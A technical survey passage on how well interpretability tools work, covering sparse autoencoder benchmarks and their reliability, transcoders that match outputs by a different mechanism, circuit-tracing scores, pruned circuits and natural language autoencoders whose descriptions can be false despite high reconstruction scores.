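They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents. SAEs with better reconstruction did not reliably do better on other metrics. The clearest case was the Matryoshka SAE, which reconstructs each activation several times, first with a small part of the dictionary and then with larger parts. This pushes general concepts into the early latents. On Gemma, with 40 to 200 active latents, it did best on five of the eight metrics. Yet with fewer than 100 active latents, four of the other six designs recovered more of the loss, so a researcher who looked only at that score would not have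 chosen it.

The metrics also diverged as dictionaries grew. Scores for loss recovered and auto-interpretation generally rose for every design, but absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR fell for most. The two rising scores therefore agreed with each other while the latents became worse at isolating concepts.

Matryoshka's lead on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model this small represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. They also advise against combining the metrics into one number, because any weighting would be arbitrary.

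### Measuring the same SAE five times

SAEBench can show which SAE is better only if its metrics are sound. In May 2026 Chanin published an audit of six SAEBench tests, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin first scored the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds, so any difference between the scores was noise.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
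|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Auto-interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, ten latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, fifty latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column shows how far apart the scores of two SAEs, each scored once, must be before a researcher can be 95% confident that the SAEs differ. If one score has standard deviation s, the difference between two scores has standard deviation s√2. Because s is estimated from only five runs, the usual multiplier of 1.96 becomes 2.78, so the threshold is 2.78 × √2 × s, or about 3.93s. For TPP, this threshold is nearly as large as the score.

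Auto-interpretation did well on this test, with a threshold of 0.016. A new seed changes which latents are sampled but leaves the judge and its instructions the same, and those also affect the score. The 0.016 threshold therefore applies only to comparisons that use the same judge and instructions, and is too small for comparing scores from different papers.

### Telling one SAE from another

Chanin then trained two sets of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them repeatedly during training. The first set had four clearly different SAEs: a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE with 50 active latents, and one of each with 100. The second had four variants of one Matryoshka design, which differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used, from one to four. Chanin trained each variant from three random seeds.

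A measure of SAE quality should generally rise during training, but SCR and TPP both fell when they were computed by removing 500 latents. With the usual SCR setting of ten latents, SCR also fell for two of the four SAEs in the first set.

Chanin ranked the SAEs by each metric and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. Papers on new designs usually compare similar SAEs, produced by changing the penalty or the training schedule. These results suggest that which SAE comes out best depends largely on the metric the paper reports.

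These correlations are coarse because each ranking has only four SAEs, so swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. Many of the metrics being compared are the same test at different settings, which should make them agree more. Even so, among the similar SAEs, sparse probing with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4.

The three seeds allowed a further check. Chanin split the variation in each metric into a part due to the variant, a part due to the training seed and a part due to fluctuation between checkpoints. In simulations with pure noise, the variant's share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. Only seven of 34 metrics passed that mark:

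- variance explained, squared error and the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction
- the share of latents that ever fire
- the 113-dataset version of sparse probing, with one latent and with five
- one of RAVEL's three scores

Spliced-in loss and auto-interpretation each reached 0.16, which Chanin counts as weak evidence of a real difference between variants.

Reconstruction error was the most consistent measure in the audit. The four variants ranked in the same order in all three seeds, with the variant that used one nested size first. That order may only mean that every extra nested size makes the full reconstruction harder. On sparse probing with five latents, the variant with two sizes scored best in all three seeds. Since the two measures consistently rank different variants first, they cannot both be measuring overall quality.

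### Known features in board games and synthetic data

To check validity directly, researchers need to know the right features in advance. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. The moves determine the board, so the researchers could test whether latents corresponded to facts such as "there is a knight on F3". They also introduced p-annealing, a training method that improved both the older scores and the new board-based ones.

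This agreement did not carry over fully to ordinary text. In SAEBench, p-annealed SAEs had less feature absorption than Gated SAEs but recovered less of the loss. Board games also provide only part of the answer, because people know where the knight is but not whether the model represents its position in those terms. An SAE could therefore score lower because it described the model correctly.

Synthetic activations remove that doubt because researchers build them from features they have chosen. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses 16,384 features, each a fixed direction in a 768-dimensional space. To make an activation, the generator selects about 34 features on average, gives each a strength and adds up their directions. Some features are far more common than others. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, where a child feature is active only if its parent is.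 The SAEs have 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the models have features.

One measure of success is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. It pairs latents with true features, one to one, in the way that makes the total similarity as large as possible, then takes the average:

MCC = (1/n) × max Σ |cos(latent, feature)|

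Suppose latent 1 has a cosine of 0.9 with feature A and 0.8 with feature B, while latent 2 has 0.7 with A and 0.1 with B. Pairing latent 1 with A and latent 2 with B gives a total of 1.0, while the opposite pairing gives 1.5. The MCC is the average cosine in the pairing with the higher total, so here it is 0.75. The benchmark also calculates each latent's F1 score as a detector of the feature it resembles most, which tests whether the latent fires at the right times.

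Variance explained ranked the SAEs differently from MCC and F1, which measure feature recovery. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 but poor variance explained. Variance explained was best for Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, but their MCC and F1 were poor. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that the features overlapped more, the Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. They were apparently using the accidental overlaps to reconstruct the activations.

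The best SAE reached an F1 of only about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the same activations with correct labels averaged 0.974, so the activations contained the information that the SAEs did not separate.

Real models may differ from this generator, in which every feature is a linear direction, and nobody knows how many features or how much overlap would be realistic. The many parent and child features may also favour Matryoshka SAEs, whose design suits such features. The benchmark's results get some support from SAEBench, where Matryoshka SAEs also combined weak reconstruction with good results on other tests.

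### How the metrics rated a perfect SAE

Chanin used the same synthetic data to test the SAEBench metrics. He trained 35 SAEs, with five designs at seven sparsity levels, and added an oracle, an artificial SAE whose latents are exactly the 4,096 most common true features. He also wrote synthetic versions of three tests. One probing task, for example, is to determine whether feature 1,347 is active.

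Sparse probing was the most valid of the three. With one latent per task, its rank correlation with MCC across the trained SAEs was 0.70. But it distinguishes SAEs less well near the top of its scale. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single-feature tasks, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP with ten latents removed had a correlation of −0.03 with MCC. The correlation was 0.42 on features that the SAEs were too small to have latents for, which were meant as a control and should have shown no correlation.

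At its usual setting, SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with SAE quality, but it ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. A developer who kept improving an SAE's SCR score would at some point move it away from the right answer. With 500 latents removed, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. This also weakens the SAEBench findings that rely on them, though the findings on absorption do not depend on either.

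None of this validates the three most common scores. Auto-interpretation needs text that a judge can read, and a synthetic feature such as feature 1,347 has no meaning in words. Spliced-in loss needs a language model to continue from the reconstruction. Variance explained is easy to calculate on synthetic data, but Chanin does not report a correlation between it and the known features.

Chanin did run a simpler check of auto-interpretation on a real SAE by shuffling the decoder, so that each latent fired as before but added some other latent's direction to the reconstruction. After the shuffle, any statement about what the latents contribute to the activation would be wrong. The auto-interpretation score stayed at 0.790. The sparse probing score did not change either, because both tests use only when latents fire. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero, so SCR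 and TPP do respond to the directions despite their other problems.

### The correlations in one matrix

The table arranges Chanin's results in the form Campbell and Fiske proposed. The reliabilities in parentheses show how well the rankings of the four similar SAEs agree, on average, across training seeds. "Pooled" marks a pair of metrics included in the average of 0.44 for very different SAEs.

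| | Variance explained | Spliced-in loss | Auto-interpretation | Sparse probing, one latent | SCR, ten latents | TPP, ten latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | (1.00) | | | | | |
| Spliced-in loss | pooled | (0.73) | | | | |
| Auto-interpretation | pooled | pooled | (0.67) | | | |
| Sparse probing, one latent | pooled | pooled | pooled | (−0.33) | | |
| SCR, ten latents | pooled | pooled | pooled | pooled | (−0.20) | |
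| TPP, ten latents | pooled | pooled | pooled | pooled | pooled | (−0.20) |
| Match with known features (MCC) | gap: none reported | gap: needs a language model | gap: needs readable text | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.03 |

The negative reliabilities mean only that the metric did not rank the SAEs consistently, since random rankings of four SAEs often give such values. Sparse probing can have no reliability and a validity of 0.70 because the two figures come from different SAEs, and a metric that cannot separate four near-copies may still separate 35 varied ones.

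The most reliable metrics are the ones with gaps in the bottom row. Researchers have the least evidence of validity for the scores they report most. The matrix also covers only one trait, dictionary quality, so it cannot show whether a score responds to something else, such as dictionary size. MCC is a narrow standard because synthetic activations are not used in any further computation. A perfect match shows that an SAE found the right features, but not that an explanation correctly describes how a model uses them.

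### Do two training runs find the same latents?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents one to one and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents were shared for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for a smaller SAE on Pythia-160M.

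Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia to see how the number of unmatched latents falls as more runs are added. After nine runs, about 35% of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the others, and the decline fitted a curve that levels off above zero better than one that doesn't. This counts against the hope that each run finds a different sample of the model's true features and that enough runs would find them all, though nine runs are few for judging where the decline ends.

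Label scores did not reliably identify latents that had no counterpart in the other SAE. Shared latents scored higher on average, but some unshared ones scored very well. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10. An auditor with only the second SAE might never learn that a latent like the first could exist.

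Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more order in the unshared latents than these figures suggest. The individual latents do not recur, but they lie in small regions of activation space that do. Similarly, two surveyors could describe the same field with different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west. Unstable latents also had little effect individually. An explanation of a whole region could therefore be faithful even where an explanation of a single latent is arbitrary, but labels and interventions usually concern single latents.

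In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply that the right training can make dictionaries consistent. They adapt a sparse-coding theorem that applies when every activation contains at most k features, the SAE reconstructs it perfectly with at most k latents, and no two different combinations of k latents produce the same activation. Given enough varied data, any two SAEs that meet these conditions must have the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the latents. In a synthetic test with 16 features in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs reached an MCC of 0.97 with the true features, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. Agreement between runs rose with recovery of the true features, which supports using agreement as a proxy for recovery.

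On a language model, matched latents in their TopK SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.80. This is compatible with the 30% figure, which is the share of latents that count as shared. If 60% of latents had a perfect partner and the other 40% had partners with a cosine of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would count as shared. The two studies do conflict on the best design, since Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than SAEs with the older sparsity penalty. In the synthetic test, TopK had the advantage of being set to the true number of active features, which nobody knows for a language model. The theorem also does not cover real SAEs, because they do not reconstruct perfectly.

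Other changes to training can increase agreement. *Aligned Training* reports that dictionaries from different seeds become more similar when training forces each latent's encoder and decoder directions to have an inner product of 1. In ordinary SAEs, latents with a higher inner product were more likely to have a match in another dictionary (a correlation of 0.65) but only somewhat more likely to have good label scores (0.32). The paper also disputes the stability claimed for archetypal SAEs, attributing it to the runs' shared starting points.

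Runs that agree may still share a mistake, because feature absorption lowers the sparsity penalty whatever the seed.

### A close match that never fires

A latent that points exactly in a known feature's direction may still fail to detect that feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this in a small network that represents 22 features in eight dimensions. Bal counted a feature as recovered if its absolute cosine with some latent's decoder direction was at least 0.90. Bal then activated the feature alone, set the matching latent to zero and measured the change in the network's output.

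In the better of two SAEs, all 22 features passed the geometric test, but the latents matched to two of them, with cosines above 0.999, never fired for those features in 500 trials. The network had stored some features as opposite directions along a single line, and the SAE learned one latent for the line. That latent matched both features almost perfectly, but latents cannot be negative, so it fired for one feature and stayed silent for the other.

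A monitor that reads the latent cannot detect the backward feature, because the latent is zero whether or not the feature is present. But changing the latent can still control the feature. When Bal forced the latent to a negative value, the backward feature's output rose by up to 310 times the average change in the other features' outputs.

In the second SAE, which had more active latents than suited the data, 18 features passed, but three of their latents never fired. Among the latents that did fire, the closeness of the geometric match correlated with the precision of the causal effect (on a logarithmic scale) at 0.86 in the better SAE, but only at 0.47 in the worse one, which needed checking more.

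The mechanism is better established than how often it occurs. Bal reports in the abstract that up to 77% of recovered features were causally inert. That figure is 17 of 22 best matches from an earlier run, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed the 0.90 threshold. The worse SAE recovered about 11% of the features in the first experiments and 18 of 22 in the repeat, so small changes in the computation had large effects. Exact opposites should also be very rare in SynthSAEBench, where a typical feature's nearest neighbour has a cosine of only about 0.15, and the benchmark's F1 score would detect a latent that does not activate.

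For GPT-2, Bal estimated directions for 83 concepts from sets of example prompts and lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matching latents never fired when its concept was present. Seven matches are too few to reliably estimate how often this happens in real models, but running the examples through the encoder once was enough to find the failure, which cosine similarity could not have revealed.

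## Can a substitute model match the original by a different mechanism?

A list of a model's features does not explain how some of them give rise to others. To study that, researchers replace parts of the model with sparse networks that are easier to read, and trace the computation through them. But a replacement may produce the right values by a method the original does not use.

### From copying activations to imitating layers

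In a transformer layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. SAE latents can describe an MLP's input and output, but the neurons in between combine the input latents in ways that vary from one input to another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) avoids this difficulty by replacing the neurons with the latents of a transcoder, a sparse network that predicts the MLP's output from its input. While attention stays fixed, a latent's direct effect on a later latent is its activation multiplied by a constant weight.

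In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) suggests that researchers, himself included, underestimated how large a change it was to move from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE's latents describe an activation that the model has already computed. A poor choice of latents may make the computation hard to follow, but Olah thinks it won't mislead anyone about it. That seems too generous, since feature absorption can mislead people about what an activation contains. Explaining an MLP with a transcoder also involves a claim about how the MLP gets from its input to its output. That claim can be false even when the transcoder predicts the output almost perfectly, and a transcoder with the wrong mechanism may give wrong outputs on text unlike the training data.

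A transcoder has to match the model's activations after every layer, which makes it somewhat less likely to use a different mechanism. Similarly, if two sorting programs must have the same memory contents after every step, they are probably running the same algorithm. But Olah's toy case shows that a transcoder can still use a different mechanism within a single layer.

### A data point that the original never memorised

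The original network in this case computes the absolute value of every number in a list. It uses two neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Each number in the training data is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly the original neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, using the point p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), and the transcoder learned an additional latent that recognises p and outputs p. A simple version of such a latent is

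m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

On p, m equals 1 and adds 1 to each of the first three outputs, which is correct. When only one or two of the three numbers are nonzero, m is 0. This method needs one active latent for p instead of the original's three, so it incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. In Olah's experiment, the ordinary latents for those three numbers also shifted so that they no longer fired on p.

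The original network processes p like any other input, so an explanation in which it recognises p is false. A small change to the input exposes the error. If x₁ rises from 1 to 1.1, the original's first three outputs become 1.1, 1 and 1. But m also rises to 1.1, so the transcoder's outputs become 1.1, 1.1 and 1.1.

These latents formed only when the data contained a repeated point and the training rewarded sparsity. Both conditions are normal for language models, whose training text repeats things like software licences. Language models also memorise some of that text, so a memorising latent in a real transcoder may accurately reflect what the model does. The transcoder's reconstruction error won't show whether it does.

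### Jacobian matching

The Jacobian of a network is the table of how fast each output changes with each input. For the first three numbers at p, the original has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The transcoder with latent m has ones everywhere. Olah proposes to penalise the difference during training:

penalty = ‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two Jacobians. Six entries differ by 1, so the penalty at p is 6, even though the reconstruction error there is zero. Computing whole Jacobians would take too much compute for a large model, but comparing how the two Jacobians act on random vectors gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. In the toy case, the penalty removed the memorising latent and left the ordinary latents slightly distorted.

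Olah describes the work as very preliminary and points out two problems. A transcoder can artificially improve its match to the Jacobian by learning latents with large weights and very negative biases, which barely fire but affect the Jacobian a lot. A sparsity penalty that more directly counts active latents reduces this problem. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will contain small effects from those other features, and a transcoder that matched it exactly would reproduce this interference.

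Transcoders for real models are far from a perfect match. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of a transcoder and the original MLP in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, and got about 0.3. Nearly all of that came from latents that closely copied single neurons. The remaining latents alone reached only about 0.05. Some of the mismatch may be harmless, given Olah's point about superposition, and the measurement covers only the effects of very small changes.

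Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement for the MLP from its own neurons, keeping only the most active ones and training a linear correction to their output. It reconstructed the MLP's output much worse than transcoders did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original. So some of the extra variance that transcoders explain doesn't matter to the model's predictions.

None of this makes SAEs safer than transcoders. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time, so the true units of each MLP are known. A transcoder for one layer had a normalised error of 0.01, and the output directions of the true neurons had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with their closest latents. An SAE trained on the same outputs had an error of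 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465. Having to predict the output from the input seems to rule out some wrong dictionaries that would still let an SAE reconstruct the output well. Still, the transcoder's latents were far from an exact match for the true neurons, even though its error was only 1% and it had the right number of latents and the right sparsity.

### Two steps collapsed into one

An ordinary transcoder imitates one layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer n is

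ŷₙ = D₁→ₙ z₁ + D₂→ₙ z₂ + … + Dₙ→ₙ zₙ

where z₁ lists the activations of the first layer's latents and D₁→ₙ contains the directions they write to layer n. The design is useful because models often repeat the same information in many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, and the cross-layer version reduced them to latents in the first layer.

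However, the same ability lets a latent skip a step that the model really takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, demonstrates this with a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer works out the two XORs:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

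The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1, b = −1, c = −1 and d = 1, then e = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and h = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while f and g are zero. Both XORs are true, so i = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one XOR were true, the sum would be 1 and i would be zero.

A cross-layer transcoder can get the same values from a first-layer latent such as ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3), which equals 4 − 3 = 1 when a = d = 1 and b = c = −1, and zero on the other 15 inputs.

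| | Original network | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | e and h each become 1 | One latent fires and writes 1 to e and h |
| Second layer | The neuron i adds e and h, subtracts 1 and outputs 1 | No latent fires, because the first-layer latent also writes 1 to i |

The trained transcoder worked in much this way. Under enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed every output of both layers perfectly, using eight first-layer latents and no second-layer latents. Four of the eight recognised the four inputs for which the answer is true, and the other four detected that one of the XORs was false. The transcoder had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network also reconstructed it perfectly, but their second-layer latents read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

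Disabling the connection between the original network's layers destroys its answer, which shows that the second step is real. Variance explained and output agreement are both perfect here, so neither detects the difference in mechanism. This is a problem for papers that rely on agreement, such as *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026), which failed to find a certain kind of circuit in a small model. Its replacement model had the same top token as the original 98.7% of the time, and the paper takes this to rule out a poor decomposition as the reason. High agreement can't rule this out, because the lookup table agrees with its original 100% of the time and has no circuit in the second layer.

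### Why the penalty favours shortcuts

Ameisen and colleagues' sparsity penalty for a latent is

tanh(c × activation × length of its output directions)

with c a constant and the length calculated over all the layers' directions joined into one long vector. Suppose that c times the activation is 2 and that each layer's direction has length 1. A latent that writes to one layer costs tanh(2), or 0.96. If it also writes to a second layer, the joined vector has length √2 and the cost rises only to 0.99. A separate latent for the second layer would cost another 0.96. So the shortcut adds 0.03 to the penalty and the faithful version adds 0.96. In designs that simply limit the number of active latents, the extra output costs nothing.

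An obvious fix is to penalize each layer's direction separately. In an online discussion of the work, someone who tried this on Qwen 3 models reported little change in how active latents were distributed across layers.

For language models the evidence is indirect. The toy-network team trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2. The cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer version, trained jointly in the same way, had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, cross-layer graphs attributed nearly all of the top prediction to latents in the first two layers, whereas per-layer graphs spread the attribution evenly across layers. The Gemma comparison used public transcoders from two sources, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

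The two tools can also give different accounts of the same behaviour. Gemma-2-2B completes a phrase from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation. The per-layer graph also contained latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them made the model predict "selling". Suppressing them had the same effect on an invented licence, which the model can't have memorised. This favours the per-layer account, although the researchers accept that the model may use a lookup table here and that the intermediate step may be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders.

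### Does it matter if the predictions are right?

One participant in the discussion cared about unfaithful circuits only to the extent that they cause wrong predictions on new inputs. The lookup table fails by that standard. For example, let a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1. In the original, e = 2 and the other three first-layer values are 0, so i = 1. The four lookup latents of the form above would all be inactive because a − b = 3 and c − d = 0, so i would be 0.

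Georg Lange, who proposed the research question, replied that faithfulness is a stronger requirement than correct predictions. His example was two models that would give the same product for every pair of numbers, although one multiplies by repeated addition and the other uses the method taught in school.

The objection seems right for someone who only wants to predict behaviour, since a difference in mechanism that never affects any output is harmless. But the difference could still affect outputs on untested inputs. It also matters to anyone who wants to change the model. A developer who relied on the lookup table as an explanation would look for the AND calculation in the first layer and find no neuron there that performs it.

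### What the circuit-tracing scores measure

Ameisen and colleagues build a replacement model by swapping every MLP in the original for the predictions of a cross-layer transcoder. Their largest replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test was harder than one on ordinary text because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Errors also accumulate because each layer receives inputs that earlier replacements have distorted.

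To study a single prompt, they therefore build a local replacement model. It copies the original's attention patterns and normalisation values for that prompt, and adds back whatever the transcoder missed at each layer. Its outputs match the original's exactly, but only because of these corrections. They then draw an attribution graph from this model. The graph's nodes are input tokens, active latents, error corrections and possible outputs, and its edges show how much each node directly contributes to another.

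Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on the error corrections, which nobody can interpret. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from latents or tokens. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to tokens rather than to errors.

Suppose that every node gets 80% of its input from the previous step and 20% from errors. Completeness is then 0.80 however many steps there are. The replacement score is 0.8², or 0.64, for a path of two steps and 0.8⁴, or 0.41, for a path of four. The published figures for one example prompt look similar:

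| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Cross-layer graphs do have shorter paths than per-layer graphs, averaging 2.3 steps against 3.7 on another prompt. Much of their advantage on the replacement score may therefore come from path length, and a transcoder that skipped a step the original model takes would score higher for the same reason. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph could not show. Ameisen and colleagues write that the cross-layer account is unfaithful if the original model also works this way.

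Both scores describe the graph, which describes the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues test whether the original model works the same way by changing something inside it and comparing the result with the graph's prediction. In one test on 20 prompts, they removed each latent's contribution from the original model and measured the effect on later latents. The size of these effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs.

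That is encouraging, but part of it is probably built in. If latent A feeds directly into latent B and attention is frozen, suppressing A's direction will nearly always reduce B, because fixed weights compute B's activation from that direction. Ameisen and colleagues say they get this effect "for free". The informative test is whether the change in B then alters a later latent C and the output as the graph predicts, since that depends on the original model's MLPs.

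A broader test compared how the original model and the local replacement model responded to the same perturbation. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries, which reconstruct activations better, were if anything slightly less faithful on this test. This is direct evidence that better reconstruction does not necessarily bring a closer match in mechanism.

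### Swapping Texas for California

The best-known intervention of this kind is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a summary of the work, explains that the graph showed the model first identifying Texas and then combining Texas with the idea of naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents in their place, the model answered "Sacramento".

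The experiment provides partly independent evidence because the original model's layers turned California into Sacramento, and the transcoder's training did not include the swap. If those layers could only connect Dallas with Austin directly, changing the state should not have produced the capital of California.

The swap is only partly independent evidence because the transcoder supplied the directions for Texas and California, and the researchers chose how strongly to change them. Ameisen and colleagues say they often have to push latents to negative multiples of their normal activation, and usually try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. The swap is strong evidence that the model can get from a state to its capital through these directions, but weaker evidence that this is its main route for Dallas, since a direct association between Dallas and Austin could operate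 alongside it. The swap also tests only one path in the graph, so it doesn't validate the rest.

### Readable circuits left after pruning

Deleting most of a model can also produce a readable substitute. In 2025 Leo Gao and others trained transformers in which only a small fraction of the weights are nonzero, then pruned them for one narrow task at a time until a small circuit remained. In a 2026 replication, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme confirmed that these circuits are usually smaller than those from ordinary models and that people can understand them, but also found that the circuits can misrepresent the model.

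The clearest case is a task with prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should complete with "him". During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Prompts with two names of the same gender distinguish these strategies. The full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such prompts, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 produced a circuit that did well on the original prompts. Many of these circuits were readable but failed to predict the full model's behavior when the genders matched, giving the right pronoun a probability near zero.

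In the replication, pruning even found circuits for a nonsense task that required "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 units were enough for more than 95% accuracy, while the sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10. In another circuit, an attention head that normally attends to the name attended equally to all the tokens, and other units responded to different things before and after pruning.

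These results count against the pruning method more than against training models with sparse weights. Pruning searches for any set of parts that gives the right answer after the rest are removed, so it can pick parts whose errors cancel. Attribution graphs may be less vulnerable because choosing their nodes doesn't involve directly optimising task performance, but the replication did not test them.

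One way to make such cancellation harder is to test many different deletions. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a model's weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. They train the pieces so that only a few are necessary on any input, and the output should stay about the same when any combination of the others is removed, including combinations chosen adversarially to do the most damage. A circuit that works only when one particular set of pieces is missing should fail this test. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and report a better balance of sparsity and reconstruction than transcoders achieve under standard training.

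## Can a false description reconstruct an activation?

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are pairs of language models that turn an activation into English text and back. Researchers score them by variance explained. People can check the text's claims, at least those about the passage the model was reading. Several groups have done so and found that most of the specific claims were false or unsupported, even in NLAs with high scores.

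### How an NLA learns to write

The verbaliser, which writes the descriptions, starts as a copy of the model under study. It is prompted to describe a vector, and the activation replaces the embedding of a placeholder token in the prompt. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into an estimate of the original activation.

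Neither copy works without training, and the verbaliser at first writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave both a warm start. They cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be thinking about at the cut. The verbaliser learned to write Claude's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from Claude's answer. Claude saw only the passage, so its answers were guesses about the model. The warm start usually brought variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4.

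Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser more the closer the reconstructor came to the original activation using its descriptions. The reconstructor trained on the same descriptions. A penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to the style of the warm start. The finished NLAs, for three Claude models, explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that this objective does not require a description to be readable, or even to be related in meaning to the activation. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while variance explained rose.

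### Swapping the words

Readable text can also be systematically false without any loss of score. Suppose an NLA always writes "French" when the passage is German and "German" when it is French, and the reconstructor has learned to undo the swap. The reconstructions are the same as before, but every claim about these two languages is wrong. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this in general. Let V be the verbaliser, R the reconstructor, h an activation and π any reversible way of rewriting descriptions. Define a second NLA by

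V′(h) = π(V(h))

R′(text) = R(π⁻¹(text))

Then R′(V′(h)) = R(V(h)) for every activation h, so both NLAs get the same reconstruction score, although a person would learn different things from reading their descriptions. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore doesn't establish what a reader will learn from the text.

The warm start makes a wholesale swap unlikely, because the NLA begins with Claude's use of words and the penalty discourages it from moving far from that. But any truth in the descriptions then depends heavily on how training began, which the score does not measure.

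### How many of the claims are true?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim in its descriptions against the source passage. The passages supported 64% of claims about theme, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were related to the passage.

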